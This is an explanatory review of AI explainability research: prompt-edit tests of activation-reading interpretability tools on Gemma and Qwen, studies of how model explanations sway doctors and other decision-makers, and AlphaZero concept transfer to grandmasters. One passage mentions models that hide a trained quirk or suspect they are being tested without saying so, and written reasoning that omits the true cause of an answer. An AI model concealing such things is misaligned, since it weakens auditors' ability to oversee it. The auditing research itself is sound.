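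Bilodeau and colleagues recommend narrowing the question instead. Someone who wants to know whether a model responds to a watermark on X-rays can change the watermark many times and look at the output, without using attribution. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in ten pixels changes the output by 1%. The test would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and give no false alarms, provided that the output can't change faster than the input. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this works for a specific suspicion but not for a general search. For tables, very few runs can be enough. The ward model has only four possible patients, so four runs are enough to answer any question about it.

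### Prompt edits as an answer key

Direct questioning also works on language models, where an edit to the prompt plays the part of the changed input. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used thousands of such edits to test explanation tools. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behaviour in ordinary use and finds out what changes it:

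1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, 30 times each.
2. Another language model reads the answers, picks out unexpected behaviours, and writes a yes-or-no question for recognising each one.
3. An investigating agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It repeats this about 10 to 15 times with different edits.
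4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain animation code. A function in the code, randomNum(max, min), picked a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then added min. With max = 10 and min = 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually wrote that it returned 2 to 9.

| Version of the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
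|---|---|
| Original | 26 of 30 |
| "max" and "min" renamed "a" and "b" | 1 of 30 |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what they do | 73% |
| The function alone, without the other code | 93% |

The names led Gemma to wrong answers, even though it often did the arithmetic correctly first. The errors generally depended on both names, since replacing either one removed most of them.

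Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results as the answer key, because many of the agent's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they kept true claims only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and false claims only if it was at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the agent had selected each of those edits as worth trying. A full investigation for the test set cost about $2.

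### What the activation tools added

The test compares two conditions. In one, a strong language model reads the conversation and estimates the probability that a claim is true. In the other, it also gets up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. A tool that explains the behaviour should improve the estimates. Karvonen and colleagues tried activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders.

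The table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
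| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for a version of it that reasons in writing. Allowing more tool calls made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool. Several members of the team had helped develop activation oracles or natural language autoencoders, so they had reason to hope for a better result.

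The tools changed the predictors' answers on roughly 8% to 16% of claims, depending on the tool, usually towards "this edit would have no effect". With the natural language autoencoder, these changes lowered Opus's accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

The tools' outputs usually described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never identified the feature as the cause. The descriptions that the predictor requested from the natural language autoencoder did so for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token in the conversations raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones, and they added almost nothing to what the predictor could get from the conversation.

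The autoencoder's descriptions helped the predictor in one case and misled it in another. In the first, Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma was representing this limitation, so the predictor correctly concluded that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would not help. In the second, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch and filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had recalled one. Gemma had copied "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool, as a predictor without the autoencoder had correctly suspected.

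Written reasoning can also leave out the cause of a model's answer. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14, it always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list. Its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. After the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen chose it in 4 of 30 answers.

The result may not extend far, because the test includes only behaviours that a clean edit to the prompt can change, and auditors can investigate those by making the edit, without a tool. They most want to read activations when no such edit exists, for example to find out whether a model suspected that it was being tested but didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on easy cases is still a bad sign for the hard ones. The tools had helped in earlier studies where researchers trained a model to hide a quirk, perhaps because the quirk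 showed up as a topic that was out of place in the conversation. By contrast, an ordinary mistake usually comes from something already in the text.

The predictors also could not alter the activations and observe the effect, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' rabbit experiment relied on this kind of intervention. Some claims may be impossible to predict without running the edit, so nobody knows how much a perfect tool could have improved the predictions.

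### Training a model to predict itself

Using the same experiments as training data gave better results. Karvonen and colleagues showed a small and a large Qwen model each its own conversations and trained them to answer yes or no to tens of thousands of claims about edits. Both models improved substantially on new conversations and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's score on the same text.

The training also carried over to a task it had not included, in which a user states an opinion or hints at the answer to a question. Before training, the small model always predicted that removing the user's opinion about a moral dispute would change its answer. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of those where it did not. The large model still predicted too few changes, identifying only 11% of the cases where its answer did change.

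This seems to come from learning regularities that an outsider could learn from the same experiments, such as how easily a user's opinion sways Qwen3-8B's answers, rather than from introspection. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a similar model from Meta, on data about themselves and on the same amount of data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

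A yes-or-no answer also requires someone to think of the right edit first. An expert would usually prefer the model to name the cause, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained the two models to write full explanations. They gave these explanations to other language models, which had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped the weaker models but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confidently worded and often wrong.

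## How explanations change experts' decisions

A confidently stated but faulty explanation can mislead both people and language models. Most doctors say they want explanations, but this does not show that they make better decisions with them. Even an explanation that accurately describes the model may leave a diagnosis unchanged or make it worse.

### Isolating the effect

To measure what explanations add, a study needs three groups of people. One group decides unaided, another sees the model's predictions, and the third sees the same predictions with explanations. The difference in performance between the first two groups is the value of the predictions, and the difference between the last two is the value of the explanations. A company that compares only the first and third groups may credit the explanations for an improvement that came entirely from the predictions.

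Researchers also need to score the cases where the model is right separately from those where it is wrong. Suppose doctors give yes-or-no diagnoses for 100 scans. On their own they get 65 right, while the model gets 80 right. The table shows invented results.

| What the doctors do | Accept a right prediction | Reject a wrong prediction | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| See predictions only | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 |
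| See explanations and agree more often with everything | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74 |
| See explanations and judge the predictions better | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84 |
| Accept every prediction | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |

In the second row, explanations raise accuracy by six points, even though the doctors catch half as many of the model's errors as before. A hospital that looked only at total accuracy would miss this increase in overreliance. These doctors would have done better by accepting every prediction. Only the doctors in the third row achieve complementary performance, meaning that they and the model together do better than either alone.

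Increasing users' trust is therefore a poor goal. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue that designers should instead aim for the right amount of trust, because too much can lead users to overlook a system's errors and too little can lead them to ignore its correct advice.

### The average effect

On average, explanations add very little accuracy. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people made classification decisions, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan. Because the tasks differed in difficulty, Haag converted every result to a standardised difference:

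g = J × (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy in the comparison group) / SD

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual people's scores vary within the groups, and J is a small-sample correction slightly below 1. An effect size of 1 would mean that explanations raised the average score by one standard deviation.

| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
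|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction and explanation against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, in studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit comes from the prediction. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, a standardized effect of 0.52 is an improvement of about 6 points, 0.09 about 1 point, and 0.05 just over half a point.

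"Risk of bias" refers to weaknesses such as unclear randomisation or researchers dropping participants after the experiment began. Haag rated 17 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and 4 as high risk. The weaker studies reported larger benefits from explanations, so the overall figure of 0.09 is probably too high. Without the four high-risk studies, it falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

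The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these estimates were too uncertain to rank. The results were also more consistent than the literature suggests. When Haag removed five unusual estimates, most of the variation between studies disappeared and the average stayed at about 0.10.

Haag left out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because what people learn in one condition can affect how they do in the next. This keeps such effects out of the average, but it also excludes a design that researchers often use with doctors, who are hard to recruit in large numbers. The analysis covers only overall accuracy, so an average near zero could mean that explanations change nothing, or that they help when the model is right and do about as much harm when it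 is wrong.

### Skin diagnosis by physicians and lay people

Two large experiments on skin diagnosis separated those two possibilities. The MIT IMES report that lay people found vague explanations convincing was based on these experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures as the preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

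In one experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The model was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same label as the prediction, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with the same people's unaided answers.

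| What people saw | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Plus heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Plus similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Plus written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every form of explanation made people follow the model more, and written explanations had the largest effect. Written explanations look best in the first column only because the model was right five times out of six. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If people had behaved the same way with a less accurate model, the gains and losses would have cancelled out at a model accuracy of about 58%, and below that the written explanations would have done net harm. A hospital can't judge the value of an explanation from an experiment without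 knowing how often the model was right.

GPT-4V also wrote plausible reasons for wrong predictions. In one case the model labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match, a standard warning sign. The mole was somewhat asymmetrical, but someone without medical training had no way of knowing that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

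In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, with software that completed names from a list of 445 skin diseases. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without the model's help and about 33% of the time with it. Wrong predictions from the model hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them.

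The physicians may have been resilient to the model's errors, as Xu and colleagues conclude, but their unaided accuracy was 11.5%, which left little room for it to fall. Accuracy also would not have fallen when a physician switched from one wrong diagnosis to a different wrong one suggested by the model. Better evidence of resilience comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the model more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

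The physicians also did not follow much of the model's correct advice. The model was right about roughly four-fifths of the photographs, but the physicians got only a third right with its help. The lay people scored 75.8%, also below the model's 83.3%, so neither group achieved complementary performance.

The physicians were no more accurate with explanations than with the prediction alone. Their first answers improved by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But written explanations brought the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 between the two, compared with 0.08 without any help. This could be useful even if the first diagnosis is no better, because a physician who knows when to be unsure can order a test or ask a colleague.

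### Doctors with a biased model

Faulty models misled physicians in an earlier experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023). The researchers asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, possibly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models deliberately biased, for example towards predicting pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays.

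| Help | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 points |

The biased models' heatmaps highlighted areas that had little to do with the disease, which should have been a warning. With the heatmaps, the clinicians regained only about 2 of the 11 points they had lost, and that gain could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that models could have systematic biases of this kind, so many may not have known what to look for.

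These clinicians started at 73.0% accuracy, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much further than in the skin experiment. This probably explains part of the difference between the two results. Medical experience alone does not protect doctors from being misled by a wrong prediction.

### Where explanations helped

Some of the more encouraging results come from dermatologists who were given explanations in the terms they use themselves. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 116 dermatologists used a system that named features such as an irregular border and marked their locations. They made diagnoses first unaided, then with the system's predictions, and finally with explanations as well. The predictions improved their accuracy, and adding explanations did not improve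 it further but did increase their confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system.

In a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues reported that explanations did raise accuracy, by 2.8 percentage points compared with predictions alone. Eye tracking suggested that disagreeing with the system took more mental effort. The gain is small but plausible, since a dermatologist can look at the marked border and decide whether it is irregular.

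The largest reported benefit for experts comes from an experiment with 101 American radiologists by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked unaided. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis. The step-by-step group's diagnostic accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than the unaided group's and 7.2 points higher than the short-answer group's.

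Part of this effect came from better predictions. Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step explanations also changed its diagnoses, so the groups saw different advice as well as different explanations.

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
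| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with a step-by-step explanation as with a short answer. The step-by-step group's advantage over the short-answer group came from receiving more accurate advice and accepting it more often when it was right. Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's mistakes, which may be true compared with the ranked list.

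When the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct, step-by-step explanations still helped the most. When they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the explanations had no significant effect. They fairly point out that this second analysis discards the cases where help made the most difference, but those are also the cases where the groups received different diagnoses. GPT-4 on its own did better than any group of radiologists.

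The result for ranked lists is more surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. Each format included only a few wrong diagnoses, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between 30% and 80% is large.

### Fraud analysts and innovation judges

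Outside medicine, Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment with professional fraud analysts is one of the closest to real work. They repeated an earlier study of online payments, which had seemed to show that the choice of explanation method mattered, but changed the parts of the setup that did not match the analysts' real job. The effect disappeared, and none of the methods measurably improved on showing the model's score alone.

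An experiment on judging proposals found that adding a written rationale to an AI recommendation could cancel the recommendation's benefit. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, Jacqueline Lane and colleagues recruited 72 experts and 156 community volunteers to screen 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social innovation. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers compared their decisions with those of a panel of four experts.

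According to a passage from the paper quoted in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales, although people complied more with those that had them. The problem was mainly with rejections. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that people agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time overall, with or without a rationale, compared with 54% for people who had not seen its recommendations. But a rationale made people more willing to reject entries, including ones the panel wanted to keep.

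A rejection may be easy to accept because almost any early proposal has faults that a fluent writer can list. Nobody yet knows which entries will succeed, so an evaluator who disagreed with the expert panel was not necessarily wrong. MIT Solve says that novice reviewers benefited most from the AI's help, but it shares the concern that persuasive rationales could lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas.

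### An explanation as a sign of competence

People may follow explained predictions more because the mere presence of an explanation makes a model seem competent. This is a sensible rule of thumb for judging people, since someone who gives reasons has usually thought about the question, but it works badly for software that can produce fluent reasons for any answer.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested how the persuasiveness of explanations affects people's decisions. The 320 lay participants predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. All of them saw GPT-4o's predictions, and three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that more persuasion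 would lower accuracy.

Accuracy was about the same in all the groups, but the explanations made people follow GPT-4o more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, even though the software showed them after every decision whether they had been correct. GPT-4o was right about 67% to 76% of the time, so following it more often prevented some errors and caused others. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations also slowed people down and made them worse at telling good predictions from bad ones.

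A more direct test uses a placebo, an explanation written for a different case. If people respond to an explanation's content, a placebo should not reassure them. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a model that predicted a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the model's SHAP values into short narratives, then acted as the readers, estimating the size of the prediction's error.

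| What the reader saw, besides the data and SHAP values | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No narrative | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Narrative for this week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Narrative for a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither narrative significantly improved accuracy. The real one raised confidence, and the placebo raised it almost as much, though the placebo's effect fell just short of statistical significance. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text matters more than its content. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but the changes in confidence are small, and the readers were language models. People may react more strongly than the models to fluent writing, or notice sooner that a narrative describes the wrong week.

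A further test altered the data on past electricity use so that it no longer fitted the season. This made the model's predictions unreliable, and the narratives faithfully described how the model had used the false figures. Readers recognised 30% of these predictions as unreliable without a narrative, but only 15% with one. With narratives, they also accepted slightly more of the predictions based on the original data (98.3%, up from 95.0%), so the narratives seem to have made them more trusting in general.

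This result shows why faithfulness is not enough to protect a reader. Every narrative could have described the model accurately and still reassured readers about a prediction that nobody should have used. For example, "Consumption was high in the preceding weeks, which raised the forecast" sounds sensible unless the reader asks whether consumption could have been that high in July.

### The cost of checking

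Overreliance can also be a reasonable response to a lack of time. Suppose a model is wrong about one patient in 20, and a doctor who spends three minutes checking each prediction finds half of the model's errors. On average, the doctor must spend two hours checking 40 predictions to find one error. Some errors are worth two hours of a doctor's time, but on a busy ward many are not. If an explanation cut each check to 30 seconds, finding an error would take 20 minutes.

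Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made little difference for easy mazes, because people could solve the maze about as quickly as they could check the AI's answer. For hard mazes, people followed wrong answers less often if they saw the AI's proposed path highlighted than if they saw only its answer. Explanations that took more effort to read helped less. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right.

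These results suggest that explanations don't always make people more trusting. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. The experiments with disappointing results may have used explanations that took as long to check as redoing the task.

### Explanations that verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the model's prediction, and that most explanations don't. A highlighted path through a maze is an exception, because anyone can check the answer by following the path to see whether it reaches the exit or runs into a wall.

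A SHAP chart might show that a patient's old age and high lactate raised the model's predicted risk of deterioration. The doctor can check both inputs against the record, but can't tell from them whether the patient will deteriorate, because patients with both signs sometimes recover.

Similarly, a fraud analyst can check the explanation "the money went to a casino abroad" against the payment record, but that doesn't show whether the payment was fraudulent, because cardholders do visit casinos on holiday. An explanation that cited a hotel booking in the same city would be more useful, because the analyst could use it to judge whether the cardholder was there.

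This argument also explains some successes. In Haag's summary of the individual studies, people decided which mushrooms were edible more accurately with explanations, and pictures of similar mushrooms helped most. A person can compare two mushrooms directly. In another study, people judging the fat content of meals were better at detecting the model's errors when they saw example images. Examples also made people more accurate at identifying wild bees, but those people tended to trust the model blindly. Across all the studies, the average benefit of examples was small and uncertain.

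An explanation can help someone verify an answer without being faithful to the model. If an AI solves a maze, a person can check the path by following it to the exit, however the AI found it. Similarly, if GPT-4 names a mass behind the right eye, a radiologist can check the diagnosis by looking for the mass on the scan, whether or not GPT-4 used it to reach that diagnosis. But the radiologist can't rely on such an explanation to learn how GPT-4 works.

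In many professional tasks, an explanation can't let the expert verify a prediction the way a path drawn through a maze can. In lending, for example, no explanation can prove that a borrower will default next year. At most, it can show that the prediction rests on a mistake, such as a wrongly recorded income. If Fok and Weld are right, the small average effect in Haag's analysis may be due to the tasks as much as to the explanations.

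### Experts and novices

An expert often has an answer in mind before reading the explanation. Orson Xu, who led the skin study, told MIT IMES that clinicians compare the AI's reasons with their own training, while lay people use them to form their initial opinion. For example, a primary care physician who suspects Lyme disease can check whether the explanation accounts for the shape of the rash, whereas a lay person who reads about an irregular border will probably see one when they look at the photograph again.

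Experts also know what an explanation leaves out. Many melanomas are asymmetrical, but so are some harmless moles, and only someone who has seen many of both knows how much weight to give asymmetry. So a written explanation can help a dermatologist check a prediction, while a patient who reads the same explanation may be persuaded without being able to check it.

The skin experiments also showed that people who deferred to the model were less accurate without its help. Xu and colleagues called people deferential if they got every photograph wrong when the model was wrong. Deferential lay people had an unaided accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for other lay people. This makes sense, since someone who knows little has good reason to follow advice. The difference is also partly a product of the definition, because each lay participant saw only two wrong predictions, and someone who is bad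 at recognising melanoma may get both photographs wrong without deferring to the model.

Experts' knowledge helps them judge a model's output only where they can apply it. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about ten points. The clinicians knew a great deal about lungs but may have had little experience of how image models fail. The radiologists who saw ranked lists followed most of the wrong lists. Physicians may do better with explanations that name a clinical sign than with heatmaps, because judging a sign is already part of their work.

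Novices are less accurate than experts to begin with, so a good model can improve their decisions more on average, as MIT Solve found with its reviewers. But they are less able to notice when the model is wrong, which puts them at greater risk of following its mistakes. An organisation that gives explained predictions to its least experienced staff may see accuracy rise but also become more dependent on the model being right.

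### Reducing overreliance

Asking people to decide before they see the prediction is a simple way to make them think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other designs with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. In one of the other designs, people had to ask for the AI's advice, and in the other they had to wait for it. Together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a prediction and explanation straight away, but did not eliminate it. People liked a design less the more it reduced their overreliance, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

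In the skin study, half of the participants judged each photograph before seeing the AI's suggestion, and the others saw the suggestion first. Seeing the suggestion first raised the share of lay people who were deferential by about 8 percentage points, which could be chance. Among physicians who saw written explanations, it raised the share by 19 points, but this figure is based on about 40 people because the physicians were spread over eight conditions. The order made no difference to final accuracy for lay people or physicians.

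Judging a case before seeing the model's advice can also make people stick to a wrong answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. The best order therefore depends on whether experts are more likely to follow wrong advice or reject correct advice. Judging first suits experts who are good at the task and work with a model that makes serious errors. It may do harm if the model is much better than the expert, as in the skin study, where the physicians already ignored a lot of correct advice.

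Showing people how uncertain a prediction is may help them more than showing them the reasons for it. In an earlier experiment that Marusich and colleagues cite, people made better decisions when they saw a prediction with its uncertainty than when they saw only the prediction. SHAP charts and heatmaps don't show this uncertainty. But the stated uncertainty has to be accurate, and a model can assign very high confidence to its prediction for an input unlike anything in its training data.

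For such inputs, Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning before the narrative when a case falls outside the range of the training data. They have not tested this, but in their experiment it could have flagged implausible figures before a fluent paragraph explained them away. They also mention arguments against the model's answer as a possible remedy, and the MIT Solve researchers similarly suggest giving reasons both to accept and to reject a proposal. Either approach would at least give experts a response to a single persuasive account, though they would have more to read.

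Xu and colleagues propose giving doctors detailed explanations only when they disagree with the model. A doctor would enter a diagnosis, then see a short rationale if the model agreed, and similar cases or conflicting signs if it did not. This directs the doctor's attention to cases where one of the two must be wrong. But if both made the same mistake, the doctor would see only the short rationale, even though nobody else was going to catch the error.

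## Learning something new from a model

Doctors who compare an explanation with their medical training can catch some of a model's mistakes. But if a model is better at its task than any person, a disagreement may mean that it has learned something experts have missed.

Chess is a convenient test of whether experts can learn from such a model, because programs have long outplayed people. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that AlphaZero's activations encode many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach some to four grandmasters. The journal version appeared in *PNAS* as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*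 (2025).

### Searching AlphaZero for concepts

AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network and a search program. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the search explores sequences of moves and replies. Schut and colleagues wanted to find the ideas behind whole plans, so they compared the sequence AlphaZero chose with weaker ones the search had also explored.

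As in TCAV, a concept is a direction in the network's activations, but nobody has to supply labelled examples. For each concept, a program solves:

minimise Σ |vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here v is the concept vector, z⁺(t) is the list of activations t moves into the preferred sequence, and z⁻(t) is the corresponding list for a weaker sequence. The concept must be at least as strong at every move t of the preferred sequence as at the same move of the weaker one. If the preferred sequence works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising Σ |vᵢ| sets most entries of v to zero, so the concept depends on few activations.

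Suppose there are only two activations, and the preferred sequence's values exceed the weaker one's by (2, −1) after the first move and by (1, 0.5) after the second. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality, so suppose also that the margin must be at least 1 after each move. The smallest solution is v = (1, 0), which gives margins of 2 and 1 and puts no weight on the second activation. Schut and colleagues also added weaker sequences that branch off later in the plan. Each one adds constraints, so fewer directions fit by accident.

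They searched two of the network's layers, where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain more than human games do. In one of these layers, activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, and those from grandmasters' games in 7,857. This is only indirect evidence of knowledge that people lack. Grandmasters may understand some positions well but avoid them because they are too risky against a human opponent or too tiring to play.

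### Filtering the concepts

Many of the vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only a single position. Schut and colleagues looked for the useful ones by testing whether each concept could be taught to another network. They first collected prototypes, positions where the concept's inequalities hold for AlphaZero's preferred plan. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, that chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the finished program on some prototypes and tested it on others.

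Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so for comparison, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students who saw prototypes improved more on the concept, reaching a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of its original training. They also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes probably taught them something beyond the concept. This teaching stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

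The search for novelty began with the choice of positions. Schut and colleagues used only those where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, which means that the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from directions found in human games and from directions found in AlphaZero's games:

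novelty = (error using k human directions) − (error using k AlphaZero directions)

The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive for every value of k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. But the novelty score compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so a concept could pass even if grandmasters already knew it but rarely had a chance to use it.

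### Teaching four grandmasters

The players were all current or former world champions, and each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

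| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened the position of Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying the solutions, and two of four afterwards.

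All four players improved, but the evidence is thin. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which looks too small. With eight gains, two losses and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin, and all the data come from four people.

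The paper describes no control group of players, although it does describe an equivalent control for the networks. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might simply have started looking for quiet, strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely search for non-obvious ideas. In a better test, other grandmasters would study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, and then everyone would try the same new puzzles. This would also control for the possibility that the second set of puzzles happened to be easier.

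Nobody told the players what the concepts were, and the researchers had trouble describing them. They described the concept behind the bishop move as including exploiting the opponent's weaknesses and improving the placement of one's own pieces, which is true of many good chess moves. People may therefore be able to learn from a model's examples before anyone can describe what they are learning. The players may also have learned something useful that only partly overlapped with the vector.

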